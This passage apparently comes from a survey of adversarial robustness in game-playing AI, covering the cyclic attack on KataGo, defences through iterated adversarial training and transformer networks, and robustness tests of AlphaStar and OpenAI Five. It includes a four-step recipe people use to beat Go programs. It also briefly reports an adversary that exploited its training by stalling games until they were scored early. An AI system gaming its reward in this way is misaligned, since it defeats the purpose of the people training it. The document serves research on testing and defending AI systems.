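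Training would have done little to correct this way of counting. Wu estimates that fewer than 0.1% of games naturally produce a large ring that isn't already safe for some other reason. Counting correctly in a ring would take a more complicated method and more of the network's capacity, and it would hardly raise the average score. But the adversary produces such a ring in nearly every game.

Wang and colleagues also looked for the error inside the network. They compared pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, so that a ring was complete in one and broken in the other, while the best move and the safety of every group stayed the same. Layer 26 of about 40 has 256 channels, each with one value for every point on the board. Two or three of these channels changed across the whole board, and there was no comparable change in earlier layers. When the ring was already broken in both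 positions, these channels no longer stood out. They also changed in a later version of KataGo that had trained on positions with rings.

The link between these channels and rings is convincing, but the evidence for it comes from only four pairs of positions. In other measurements, the later version began to diverge at around layer 21, so the error may start before layer 26. The team did not test whether altering the channels would improve KataGo's judgement.

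### Why more search is not enough

With unlimited search, KataGo would never make a mistake. To see how much a realistic amount of search helps, the team's expert took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits a move and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. When KataGo searched these ten positions again, it chose a winning move in two at 5,000 visits, in five at 50,000 and in eight at 500,000.

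Those games came from an older adversary that had trained against at most 256 visits. The final adversary prepares its captures further ahead. In 25 of its wins against KataGo at ten million visits, KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture came an average of 8.4 moves beforehand, compared with 6.4 in 25 games with less search. Until the search reaches the capture, it relies on a value network that rates the ring as safe, and every extra move multiplies the number of lines to check. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

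The adversary lost nine of the 50 games at a million visits, but in five of those losses it had reached a winning position and then let the ring escape. It had predicted KataGo's replies as though KataGo played without search, so its predictions missed KataGo's defence. In all five positions, it found the right move once it simulated enough of KataGo's search, and in two of them 10 simulated visits were enough. The drop in its win rate from 97.3% to 82% therefore overstates how much search improved KataGo's evaluation of rings.

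### Other programs and a human attacker

Without further training, the cyclic adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, both at settings stronger than any human. These rates are low, but a novice-level player should never beat either program. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, one of the researchers calculates that someone who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked player would rank among the top 250. The adversary was also at a disadvantage, because its search still used KataGo's network to predict the other programs' moves. Wu found that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program, MiniGo, all badly misjudged positions with rings.

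A person can also carry out the attack. The essay gives a recipe for strong players:

1. Build a small group inside the program's territory, with just enough space to live.
2. Let the program surround it.
3. Loosely surround the surrounding stones, so that they cannot connect to the rest of the board.
4. Fill their liberties. The program will usually play elsewhere instead of saving them.

Kellin Pelrine, the expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. According to FAR AI's *Human games*, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program on the Go server KGS. In the remaining game he captured the ring but lost on points. He also beat JBXKata005 after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a top professional beat almost any opponent. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000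 visits a move, and won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits.

Some readers of the essay argued that the credit belonged to the computer that discovered the attack. The essay's author compared Pelrine to a chess player who prepares with a computer and then wins the game alone. Pelrine's wins show that the attack is a general plan that a player can adapt during a game, because a memorised sequence of moves would have stopped working as soon as the program varied its replies.

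### A cycle at the top of the game

Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and beat the passing adversary by more than 250 points in both of their games. The cyclic adversary also played more than 2,300 public games on KGS, where it ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice level. Against both Wang and the KGS players, it used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would have helped it much, because attacks trained on one version of KataGo often work poorly even against another version.

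KataGo would easily beat a novice, the novice beats the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo, so the three form a cycle.

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) give a reason to expect few cycles involving a player as strong as KataGo. They picture a game as a spinning top, where height represents a strategy's strength and width represents the number of cycles among strategies of that strength. The top narrows towards its upper end, so strong play should be mostly transitive. *JiangJun* (2023) found this pattern in game records for xiangqi, or Chinese chess, where non-transitivity was greatest at middle ratings and declined towards both extremes.

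Both works measure non-transitivity with Nash clusters, which group strategies that appear in the same equilibrium mixture. In a population with only KataGo and the novice, each would have its own cluster, because always choosing KataGo is the equilibrium. With the adversary added, the equilibrium gives each of the three about a third of the weight, assuming KataGo always beats the novice, the novice always beats the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo 97.3% of the time. This puts the novice in the same cluster as KataGo.

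The spinning top may still describe how people and programs usually play, since hardly anyone plays like the adversary. But that also means records of ordinary games cannot show that a strong program has no such cycles. An attack that works on a strong player can also fail against a weaker one. At one stage of its training, the adversary was beating KataGo's latest network without search while winning less and less often against an early snapshot. The researchers suspect that the snapshot did better because, like a beginner, it made many unnecessary defensive moves, some of which happened to save its stones.

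### Separate attacks on Go programs

Timbers and colleagues independently attacked a replica of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose training method KataGo builds on. Their adversary also used tree search and queried the replica's policy. It learned to beat the replica at every level of search they tried, but took significantly longer to learn when the replica searched more.

The attack in the example examined resembles the passing attack. The board is almost full when both players pass, and AlphaZero loses because dead stones remain. AlphaZero's value network gave passing a 100% chance of winning. In one case, the search reduced this to 23%, but passing had already collected so many visits that AlphaZero passed anyway. This is separate evidence that self-play can leave a program badly misjudging when to end the game, but it does not show that AlphaZero misjudges rings.

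Wang and colleagues cite later results from the same project, in which the adversary won 90% of games against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero at 800 visits. They estimate that AlphaZero at 800 visits played at a level between top-300 human and slightly superhuman.

In chess, Timbers and colleagues trained an adversary that beat a replica from early in training but not one that had trained at least twice as long. They think the adversary never won often enough against the later replica to start learning. The failure may be due to the attack method as much as the replica's strength, since the curriculum used against KataGo was meant to solve this problem.

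Lan and colleagues added stones to single positions rather than playing whole games. Adding two stones that should have made no difference led KataGo, using 50 visits, to choose a losing move in 58% of the games tested. Against networks without search, the success rate was above 90%. Amateur players confirmed that 90% of the examples they checked contained an obviously inferior move.

In one example, KataGo abandoned a winning capture to save four stones. Its policy network gave the right move such a low probability that a 50-visit search missed it. This suggests that KataGo's errors with little search are not limited to rings of stones.

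### What the losses count against

Nobody can compute perfect play in Go, so KataGo was bound to have weaknesses, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They could not know beforehand how much compute it would take to find one, or how difficult it would be to use. The cyclic attack took little compute compared with KataGo's training, and a strong amateur could learn it. The low compute alone would be weak evidence of a flaw in KataGo, because a better-designed program can also beat an older one with less training. But the attacking program loses to novices, which a better program would not. The attack was also easy to miss. KataGo had been public since 2019, and the researchers know of no one who had used these weaknesses against it before.

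Another reply is that the comparison with people is unfair. The cyclic adversary trained on about a million games, mostly against versions of KataGo that never learned from their losses, while a person who lost a ring of stones this way would probably watch for it in the next game. Nobody has tested a professional under the same conditions, and one who played a million games without learning from them might have weaknesses too. This weakens the claim that people are more robust than KataGo, though a person who had played for a few months might still avoid KataGo's blunder without any preparation. Programs also usually stay fixed while people use them, so an attacker can repeat a successful plan until the developers retrain the program.

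KataGo's average strength is also unaffected. Someone who does not know the attack still has almost no chance against it at normal settings. According to Wu, a notable large ring comes up only once every few years in top professional play, and it is usually news in the Go world. Whether the title *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* is right depends on whether "superhuman" means beating ordinary opponents or prepared ones.

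## KataGo: what happened when defences were added

In December 2022, David Wu changed KataGo's training so that 0.08% of its self-play games began with a cyclic attack under way. He used hand-written positions based on the original adversary's strategy. KataGo played both sides, so its networks could learn how such positions end. Wu later added positions that online players had found, and the share of these games grew to a few tenths of a percent. He had estimated that fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games produce a large ring in real danger, so the added games probably outnumbered those that arose naturally.

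Networks trained this way learned to beat the original adversary, although its win rate fell sharply only after several hundred million training steps. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the adversary by continuing its training against the improved KataGo. The fine-tuned adversary won 47% of games against a network from May 2023 that used 4,096 visits a move. The original adversary had won 97% against the undefended program at that setting, so five months of the new training had roughly halved the adversary's win rate.

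Tom Tseng and several of the same researchers tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025. They regarded Go as a favourable place to look for a defence because the programs are far stronger than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and in a zero-sum game playing well does not conflict with being hard to exploit. They also had a specific attack to defend against, and people can easily teach a novice to stop it.

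### What would count as a defence

Tseng and colleagues define robustness in three ways, none of which depends on a particular attack.

Human robustness means that the program does not lose through blunders that a person would avoid. The test is hypothetical. An observer who knows everything about the game can hand some of the program's moves to a player of ordinary skill. If that player would consistently and deliberately turn a loss into a win, the program is not human-robust. The observer picks the moment, so the player does not need hindsight. The word "deliberately" excludes lucky habits. For example, some beginners rush to capture stones that are already dead, which can accidentally wreck an attack, but they stop once they learn the moves are wasted. The early KataGo snapshot whose unnecessary defensive moves sometimes saved its stones would get no credit for those moves.

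Training-compute robustness is the minimum compute an attacker needs to train an adversary. For an adversary that wins half its games, this can never exceed the compute used to train the victim program, because a second copy of that program would also win half. It therefore makes sense to express an attacker's compute as a share of the victim's.

Inference-compute robustness is the rate at which extra search helps the program overcome an attack. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues had each program play a copy of itself fixed at 512 visits and measured how quickly the copy's win rate fell as the program searched more. If an adversary's win rate falls more slowly than the copy's, extra search corrects the weakness under attack less well than it corrects ordinary mistakes.

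### Training from ring positions

The researchers began with a KataGo network from December 2023, which had received more than twice as much training on ring positions as the May network. They attacked it in two ways.

For one attack, the researchers started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to capture rings of stones, hoping that it would find a different strategy. It did, and won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, after training with 6% as much computation as KataGo. They estimate that KataGo is superhuman from about 64 visits.

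In the gift attack, KataGo plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two of its stones, apparently expecting to capture one in return. But Go's superko rule forbids any move that would recreate an earlier position, and the adversary has arranged the board so that KataGo's recapture would do that. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life. Even without the rule, the gift would not have helped KataGo. KataGo had trained with superko rules, and its network receives an input that marks the moves they forbid. It probably made this mistake because the superko rule almost never affects which move is best, so training did little to teach the network to account for the rule in this shape. Wu found that older networks misjudged these positions too.

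The adversary also learned to exploit its training by prolonging games with repeated captures until they reached the 900-move limit, when the program scored the unfinished board. The researchers worried that it might learn to stall in positions that were winning only if scored early, so they counted games that reached the limit as losses. Their share fell from 59% to 22%, and then to zero after the researchers increased the penalty.

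For the other attack, the researchers fine-tuned the cyclic adversary for several months against each new KataGo network as it came out. The fine-tuned adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. Unlike the original adversary, it built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. The researchers suspect KataGo's extra training had reduced the number of attacks that worked.

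In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. The cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3% against a network from May 2024, and the gift adversary lost all 200 test games at 512 visits. The researchers then fine-tuned another cyclic adversary, which built a larger, oblong ring. It beat the May 2024 network in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. The fine-tuning took the equivalent of 293 days on one V100 GPU, and the win rate was still rising when they stopped. This adversary also beat older KataGo networks, so the weakness probably existed before Wu added the latest positions.

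### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's training positions came from attacks that someone had already found. Tseng and colleagues tried to find new ones automatically, starting from the undefended KataGo of 2022 and the original cyclic adversary. They repeated two steps nine times:

1. Train KataGo until its win rate against the latest adversary levels off. It plays 18% of its games against a fixed copy of that adversary and the rest against itself.
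2. Train the adversary against a fixed copy of the improved KataGo, until it wins most games or exhausts its computing budget.

About 90% of KataGo's training data still came from self-play, because KataGo learns from both players' moves in self-play but only from its own moves in games against the adversary. In preliminary tests, a self-play share of 80% or less often made KataGo much weaker in ordinary play, while a share of 95% or more made it slower to learn to defend against the adversary. At about 90%, the final version still lost 66% of its games against the original KataGo it was trained from, with both using 4,096 visits.

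KataGo soon beat each adversary it trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and it kept beating the earlier ones because their games stayed in its training data. Its win rate rarely reached 100%, although the adversaries were weak players with one effective plan.

The ninth adversary served as a test because KataGo did not train against it. It won 59% of games against the final KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. According to the paper, training this adversary took 26% as much compute as training the victim. Both totals include the original adversary and the first eight rounds of attack, because the victim had trained against those adversaries and the ninth was built from them. The ninth round of attack alone took 1,005 GPU-days, less than 4% of the victim's total.

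Adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against their own victims once those victims used 16 visits or more. The ninth adversary beat the same victims even when they searched much more, so the earlier adversaries probably failed because they had stopped improving too soon, not because the defence worked.

All nine adversaries captured rings, but with variations. The second built a very large group inside the ring, while the fourth to sixth built small ones. The seventh and eighth added kos, points where the players can take turns recapturing a single stone, and the ninth settled on a small diamond. These differences hardly matter to a person, who in the researchers' examples could defend by capturing the group inside before losing the ring around it. But KataGo did not reliably apply what it had learned from one variation to the next.

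A real attacker would not have had the intermediate versions of KataGo to practise on, so the team trained another adversary directly against the final one, starting from the same early version that had produced the gift attack. This adversary still learned a cyclic attack. With less than 5% of the victim's training computation, it won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. It won 13% even without using any search.

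This adversary gets KataGo to build bamboo joints into the ring. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones separated by two empty points. If the opponent plays on one of these points, the owner plays on the other and stays connected. In an example game described on the project's page *Iterated adversarial training*, the first joint appears at move 24 and a large ring by move 102. At the end of such an attack, the adversary threatens to split a joint, and KataGo connects it, as it normally should. But this fills the ring's last liberty, and the adversary captures the ring on the next move. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing any of several stones the adversary had left exposed.

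### Replacing the convolutional network

The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a transformer instead of changing the training games. Convolutional layers mostly pass information between neighbouring points, which is why Wu suspected that KataGo counts the liberties of a ring more than once. A transformer's attention mechanism can pass information directly between any two parts of the board within one layer. If convolutions caused the weakness, a Go program built on a transformer should not have it.

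Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer vision transformer, which divides the board into two-by-two squares of points. They trained it from scratch through self-play, using none of KataGo's games, for 563 GPU-days. They estimate that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

The original cyclic adversary, which had never played against the transformer program, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. That rate is low but notable, because the adversary loses to amateurs. After fine-tuning, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The transformer misjudged rings even on 11 × 11 boards, where information has less distance to travel.

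As a control, the team trained a smaller convolutional network with the same settings. The adversary trained against the transformer also beat this network, so the weakness it exploited was not specific to transformers. In both networks, the weakness appeared early in training, and with more training they played better but became more vulnerable to the original adversary. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, which suggests that transformers may have a slight advantage.

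### How much harder the attacks became

The table shows the adversaries' win rates at three levels of search by the program under attack. The second column shows the computation used to train each adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, as a share of the computation used to train the program.

| Program and adversary | Share of computation | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
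|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022: original cyclic | 10% | – | 97% | – |
| KataGo, May 2023: fine-tuned cyclic | 13% | – | 47% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023: gift | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023: fine-tuned cyclic | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024: larger ring | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds: ninth adversary | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds: bamboo joints | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
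| Transformer: fine-tuned cyclic | 467% | – | – | 78% |

The 10% for the original attack replaces the earlier estimate of about 14%, because Tseng and colleagues put KataGo's own training cost higher.

Training on ring positions made KataGo's search much more useful against adversaries. The original adversary won 72% of games against the undefended KataGo even at ten million visits, while the best adversary against the May 2024 network won 56% at 65,536 visits. However, the win rates of the strongest attacks on every defended program still fell more slowly with search than the yardstick. It is less clear whether the defence made adversaries harder to train. Training the adversary took 3,671 GPU-days, up from 2,223, but KataGo's own training total nearly doubled over the same period, so the adversary's compute as a fraction of KataGo's stayed about the same.

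The nine rounds gave the best protection against adversaries trained without access to the intermediate versions. Neither of the two such adversaries won more than 5% of games at 4,096 visits, where the original adversary had almost always beaten the undefended program. Both had stopped improving at high levels of search. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether further training would have helped, because the original adversary also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked. The ninth adversary's wins at 65,536 visits also show that the defended program has a weakness even at that level of search.

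The transformer's share of 467% is high mainly because the program had received so little training. The fine-tuning itself took 409 GPU-days, about three quarters as many as training the transformer.

Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 used to train KataGo to resist them. A developer who wants to stay ahead of attackers has to do both kinds of training, because KataGo can't practise against an attack until somebody has found it, whereas an attacker needs only one variation that the developer missed.

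Tseng and colleagues suggest finding attacks with less compute, so that a program can train against many more of them, or developing training methods that generalise better from a few examples. They also suggest letting the program keep learning while an attacker practises against it. Their experiments did not test this, because every adversary trained against fixed victims.

### What causes the weakness

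A shortage of rings in KataGo's self-play games is clearly part of the cause, since adding them corrected most of the known errors, but it is unlikely to be the whole cause. By the ninth round, KataGo had been through thousands of GPU-hours of defensive training, with nearly a fifth of its games against opponents that built rings, and it still lost to a new kind of ring. It seems to have learned to judge particular rings without learning what they have in common.

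The double counting that Wu suspected in 2023 would explain this, since a slightly different ring could give a different wrong total. The transformer experiment rules out one version of his explanation, in which only convolutional networks make the error. Tseng and colleagues go further and say that convolutions are not the cause, although they allow that a much deeper transformer might not have the weakness. The experiment also does not show whether both kinds of network learn the same faulty rule. A transformer can compare distant stones directly, but its training does not force it to when a simpler count gives the right answer in nearly every game.

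The architectures also differ less than they appear to. In an interview published in March 2026 by Go Magic, a website for Go players, Wu explained that he had added parts to KataGo's network early on that gather information from the whole board within a single layer. KataGo misjudged rings even though it already had some means of using information from beyond a stone's neighbours.

Architecture may still affect how often the error occurs. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, an early version of which appeared in 2024, describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. The network reduced the mean squared error in recognising circular patterns from 2.58 to 1.07, and in 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues it lowered the attack's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. These figures are evidence that the hybrid network judges known rings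 better. They do not yet show that it is harder to exploit, because the games were recorded from an old adversary, and KataGo's performance against old adversaries has been a poor guide to its performance against new ones.

In the 2026 interview, Wu gave a broader explanation that does not depend on convolutions. In Go, an eye can be real or false, and a false eye does not help keep a group alive. A common rule of thumb is that an eye is probably false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. The rule fails for the two-headed dragon, a group that loops back on itself and has two eyes that both look false. The loop keeps the stones connected, so the eyes work as real ones and the group lives. Wu says people sometimes misjudge this shape too, but usually understand it once someone explains it. A network that had learned the rule from ordinary groups would apply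 it to looped groups and get them wrong, whatever its architecture. Wu also says nobody is entirely sure why networks make these mistakes.

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause. A program that only plays an opponent with its own strength and style of play may settle on a method of judging groups that works in those games, with no pressure to develop a better one. The attack has also worked on ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt, which probably all learned in much the same way. However, these programs also all use deep neural networks, so their shared weakness doesn't show whether self-play or deep learning in general is responsible. Tseng and colleagues leave both possibilities open. FAR AI's summary, *Beyond the Board*, also mentions the strategic nature of Go as a possible cause.

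Training a Go program by another method could help to separate these causes. Tseng and colleagues suggested policy-space response oracles and the method behind DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, but did not train a Go program with either. Even if such a program had no trouble with rings, researchers would still have to test whether it had learned the general idea or had only encountered more kinds of ring in training.

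### Nim

In some games, such as Nim, self-play misses a simple feature even when nobody is trying to exploit it. Two Nim players take turns removing as many counters as they like from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Nim is an impartial game, meaning both players have the same moves available in every position.

Mathematicians have known the winning strategy for more than a century. It involves writing the size of each heap in binary and counting the 1s in each column. If every column has an even number of 1s, the player to move will lose against correct play. Otherwise, that player can win by making every column even. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the binary numbers are 011, 100 and 101. Only the middle column has an odd number of 1s, and taking two counters from the heap of 3 makes it even.

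If every heap has one counter, the player to move wins when the number of heaps is odd and loses when it is even. This property, called parity, is hard for neural networks to learn. Adding or removing a single heap reverses the answer, so a network that misses one place where a heap might be can do no better than guess. A partly correct method earns no partial reward, unlike in Go, where a rough estimate of territory is useful.

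In *Impartial Games* (2022), Bei Zhou and Søren Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim and found that adjusting its training settings helped little. They conclude that such algorithms need substantial changes to cope with impartial games. They also ran controlled experiments to separate the limits of reinforcement learning from the difficulty that networks have with parity, and argue that the problem goes beyond parity because the difficulties compound. Self-play could compound them because, if the value network is only guessing, the search built on it cannot find much better moves, and the next round of training data will be little better than the last.

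Nim therefore supports the view that self-play can fail to teach a feature that people can describe in a few sentences. It is weaker evidence about the cause of KataGo's errors. Parity matters in every position of Nim, so rarity cannot explain the program's failure there. Rings are rare in Go, and KataGo improved a great deal once its training included more of them. A network may fail to learn a feature because it seldom meets it, or may be unable to learn it despite meeting it constantly.

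### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

In the March 2026 interview, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it once misjudged, because its training includes many more examples. But he called the underlying problem unsolved, since nobody knows how to make a network reliable in all such positions. The outcome can depend on how many liberties each group has, which liberties the groups share, the size of their eyes, whether there is a ko, and whether three or four groups are fighting at once. A network that learns from examples has to learn each combination separately, so however many examples Wu adds, it can still misjudge some large ring with an unusual combination. The interview is an edited podcast conversation, so some of his remarks may be older than their publication date.

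KataGo's public training run was still improving its networks in May 2026, according to the release notes for version 1.16.5. The project released transformer networks that summer. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, which sells game analysis, reports that they analyse games better at about the same speed and misread complicated fights less often, but it does not mention rings. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained was weaker than a convolutional network with the same amount of search, so the new design clearly plays better than theirs. That is little evidence of robustness, because their transformer was vulnerable too.

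As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published an attack on the new networks, or any new attack on KataGo since those against the May 2024 network. Nobody appears to have published a defence that held up against a newly trained adversary at every level of search, either. Tseng and colleagues did not test the larger convolutional networks that KataGo began releasing in May 2024, because their software would have needed further work to run them. The most recent measured win rates are therefore more than two years old and may overstate or understate how easy KataGo is to beat today.

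An official match in 2026 provides newer evidence of KataGo's ordinary strength. Its opponent was Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that people can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms, so Shin received a two-stone handicap and extra time. He won two of the three games. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, had used the cyclic attack to beat an earlier version of KataGo after giving it nine stones.

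## StarCraft II and Dota 2: training against many opponents

KataGo learned from games against itself, and the attacks on it began only after it was superhuman. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, faced opponents trained to beat it throughout its own training. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a league of twelve learning agents, nine of which trained to find weaknesses in the others. AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of ranked human players, but the games behind that ranking did not test whether someone could learn to beat it by playing it repeatedly.

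In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. Each player chooses one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and buildings. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units. An army that beats one kind of army often loses to another, so strategies easily form cycles.

### The league

The league has three kinds of agent, and they differ mainly in whom they play.

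- The three main agents, one per race, are the ones meant to play people. They play 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against frozen copies of all kinds of player from earlier in training. The remaining 15% are against old main exploiters and earlier main agents that they can no longer beat.
- The three main exploiters train only against the main agents. When one beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps, a frozen copy of it joins the league and the exploiter starts again.
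- The six league exploiters train against frozen copies of every kind. They look for strategies that no player in the league can beat, even if those strategies would be easy to beat once known.

Main agents therefore keep training against the strategies that exploiters have found. Each of the twelve agents trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's TPU chips, and the league ended with almost 900 frozen players. The design resembles policy-space response oracles, except that each kind of agent has its own rule for choosing opponents.

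Fictitious play would choose all earlier players equally often and waste most games on opponents the agent already beats. The league instead picks opponent B for agent A with a probability proportional to

(1 − x)^p,

where x is A's chance of beating B and p is a positive number that sets how strongly the choice favours hard opponents. Suppose an agent beats nine opponents 90% of the time and a tenth only 30% of the time. With p = 2, each of the nine has a weight of 0.01 and the tenth has a weight of 0.49, so the tenth appears in 84% of games instead of 10%.

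When all opponents count equally, a rare counter-strategy hardly affects the agent's average result, just as a rare position hardly affects a Go program's win rate. The new weights move training towards improving the agent's worst result, although only against opponents already in the league. Struggling agents instead use the weight x(1 − x), which favours evenly matched opponents.

Trial and error alone would rarely discover a new strategy in StarCraft. An agent that fights well with ground units will lose more often if it starts building aircraft, and using aircraft well takes thousands of precise actions. So all agents start from a policy that imitates players in 971,000 recorded games. A penalty keeps them close to that policy, much as in the Diplomacy agent Diplodocus. Main agents also sometimes earn extra reward for following the opening and choice of units from a randomly chosen human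 game.

### Average strength and worst results

Vinyals and colleagues trained simpler versions to see what each part contributed, using one map, with Protoss on both sides, for up to 10 billion steps. The table compares four ways of choosing opponents, all without exploiters. The last column shows the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents during training | Elo | Lowest win rate |
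|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally (fictitious play) | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, hard ones more often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest version, half hard past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Agents trained by self-play were rated only 21 Elo points below those trained by the mixed method, but they lost more than half their games against at least one earlier version of themselves. Fictitious play avoided this forgetting but produced a much weaker agent in the same number of steps.

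Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' Elo from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The test opponents included 20 early league exploiters from the full run, which may have favoured agents that had practised against similar opponents. Vinyals and colleagues also measured how well each league does against a rival league when both choose their best mixture of agents. The score rose from 6% with main agents alone to 35% with main exploiters added, and to 62% with league exploiters added as well. They treat this score as a measure of exploitability, but it counts only opponents already in one of the leagues, and a newly trained best response might do better.

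Human games mattered even more. An agent trained without them reached an Elo of only 149, below the game's built-in "very easy" bot at 418. An agent trained only to imitate human games reached 936, and reinforcement learning raised this to 1,020. Adding a penalty for departing from human play raised the Elo to 1,400, and adding rewards for following human strategies raised it to 1,540. At this scale, training on wins and losses alone did not produce a competent player, and much of the league's variety came from human play.

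In the full run, the team also tested the main agents against 17 strategies kept out of training, such as attacking with early flying units. The main agents beat a steadily rising share of these strategies, where beating a strategy meant winning most of 160 games against it. Among the Protoss players, the team counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. Some of this difference arose because the league contained more exploiters than main agents.

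### How hard the exploiters tried

The main exploiters' ratings fell as training went on, which Vinyals and colleagues take as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. A main exploiter has much the same task as the adversary that beat KataGo, so this result is the closest the paper comes to testing the main agents against a trained attacker.

It was a milder test, though. The main agents kept learning while the exploiters trained, so an exploiter could lose its advantage before it finished developing an attack. Each exploiter also trained for at most 4 billion steps before starting again. At the reported speed of about 50,000 steps a second, that is roughly a day, or 2% of the main agents' training time. The adversary behind the cyclic attack used about 10% of KataGo's training computation, and it could beat deeper searches only near the end of its training.

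The ratings are also an indirect measure, because they come from games against the whole league. A specialist could drop in the ratings and still beat the main agent it had trained against.

The paper reports no experiment that trained a new opponent against the final, frozen AlphaStar. Researchers have run such tests in smaller games, where training against a population often delayed adversaries but did not stop them. StarCraft may be different, since AlphaStar's league was far larger and its exploiters more specialised, but the published results are not enough to tell.

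### AlphaStar against people

In December 2018, a preliminary version of AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. Every game was Protoss against Protoss on the same map, although TLO normally played a different race. DeepMind's post *AlphaStar* (January 2019) says that league training finds the approaches that are "most reliable and least likely to go wrong". But the professionals faced several agents, so what they learned from one game might not apply to the next.

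MaNa then beat a new agent in a live exhibition game in January 2019. This agent had trained for only seven days and had to move a camera as people do, whereas the earlier agents could observe every visible unit on the map at once. According to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a report on the StarCraft site TL.net, the agent built a large army of Stalkers, which are mobile ranged units. MaNa scouted carefully and overpowered them with Immortals, slower units that are strong against Stalkers.

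Viewers disagreed about why MaNa won. One who had watched the replay thought the agent was well ahead until MaNa began harassing its base with a Warp Prism, a flying transport, and it got stuck trying to respond. Others credited the camera restriction or MaNa's better idea of what to expect. The first explanation would mean that MaNa had found a weakness to exploit, while the camera explanation would mean that he had beaten a somewhat weaker player.

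One game is not enough to distinguish between these explanations. DeepMind's internal ratings for the camera version and the earlier one were almost equal, but in a later experiment by Vinyals and colleagues, an imitation agent playing a built-in bot won 87% of games with the camera and 96% without it.

The final AlphaStar used the in-game camera, had a limit on how fast it could act, and played all three races on Battle.net, the game's official online service. Against opponents matched to its strength, it won 25 of 30 games as Protoss and 18 of 30 each as Terran and Zerg. Its ratings were 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg, all in Grandmaster, the highest league. The imitation policy alone had outranked 84% of players.

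AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts against people who had agreed to take part in the experiment but did not know when they were facing it. Anonymity made the ratings more reliable because people could not prepare for AlphaStar, but it also removed their best opportunity to find a weakness. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the games do not directly measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar through repeated play. They stopped evaluating an earlier version after its anonymity was compromised.

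### OpenAI Five and the public

People had that opportunity with OpenAI Five, a program that plays Dota 2. In this game, two teams of five players, each controlling one hero, try to destroy a building in the other team's base. OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, 2–0 on 13 April 2019. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) explain that winning one important match does not prove a broad understanding of the game. They therefore opened the program to the public for four days to see whether creative or unusual play could consistently exploit it.

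OpenAI Five played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of them. This figure counts as wins 3,140 games that people abandoned, often because they were losing. OpenAI Five won 4,075 of the other 4,117 games, or 99.0%.

Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games, so at least 13 of those wins came from teams that had already beaten the program. Berner and colleagues do not identify the repeat winners or say how many games they played. Some may have found a plan that worked repeatedly, or they may have been strong teams that kept playing.

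The result is good evidence that OpenAI Five could handle unfamiliar human opponents, but weaker evidence that no simple exploit existed, since the teams played an average of just over two games each. The cyclic attack on KataGo, for example, apparently went unnoticed through years of public play. The public games also excluded many unfamiliar situations, because players could use only 17 of 117 heroes and could not buy items that let one player control several units.

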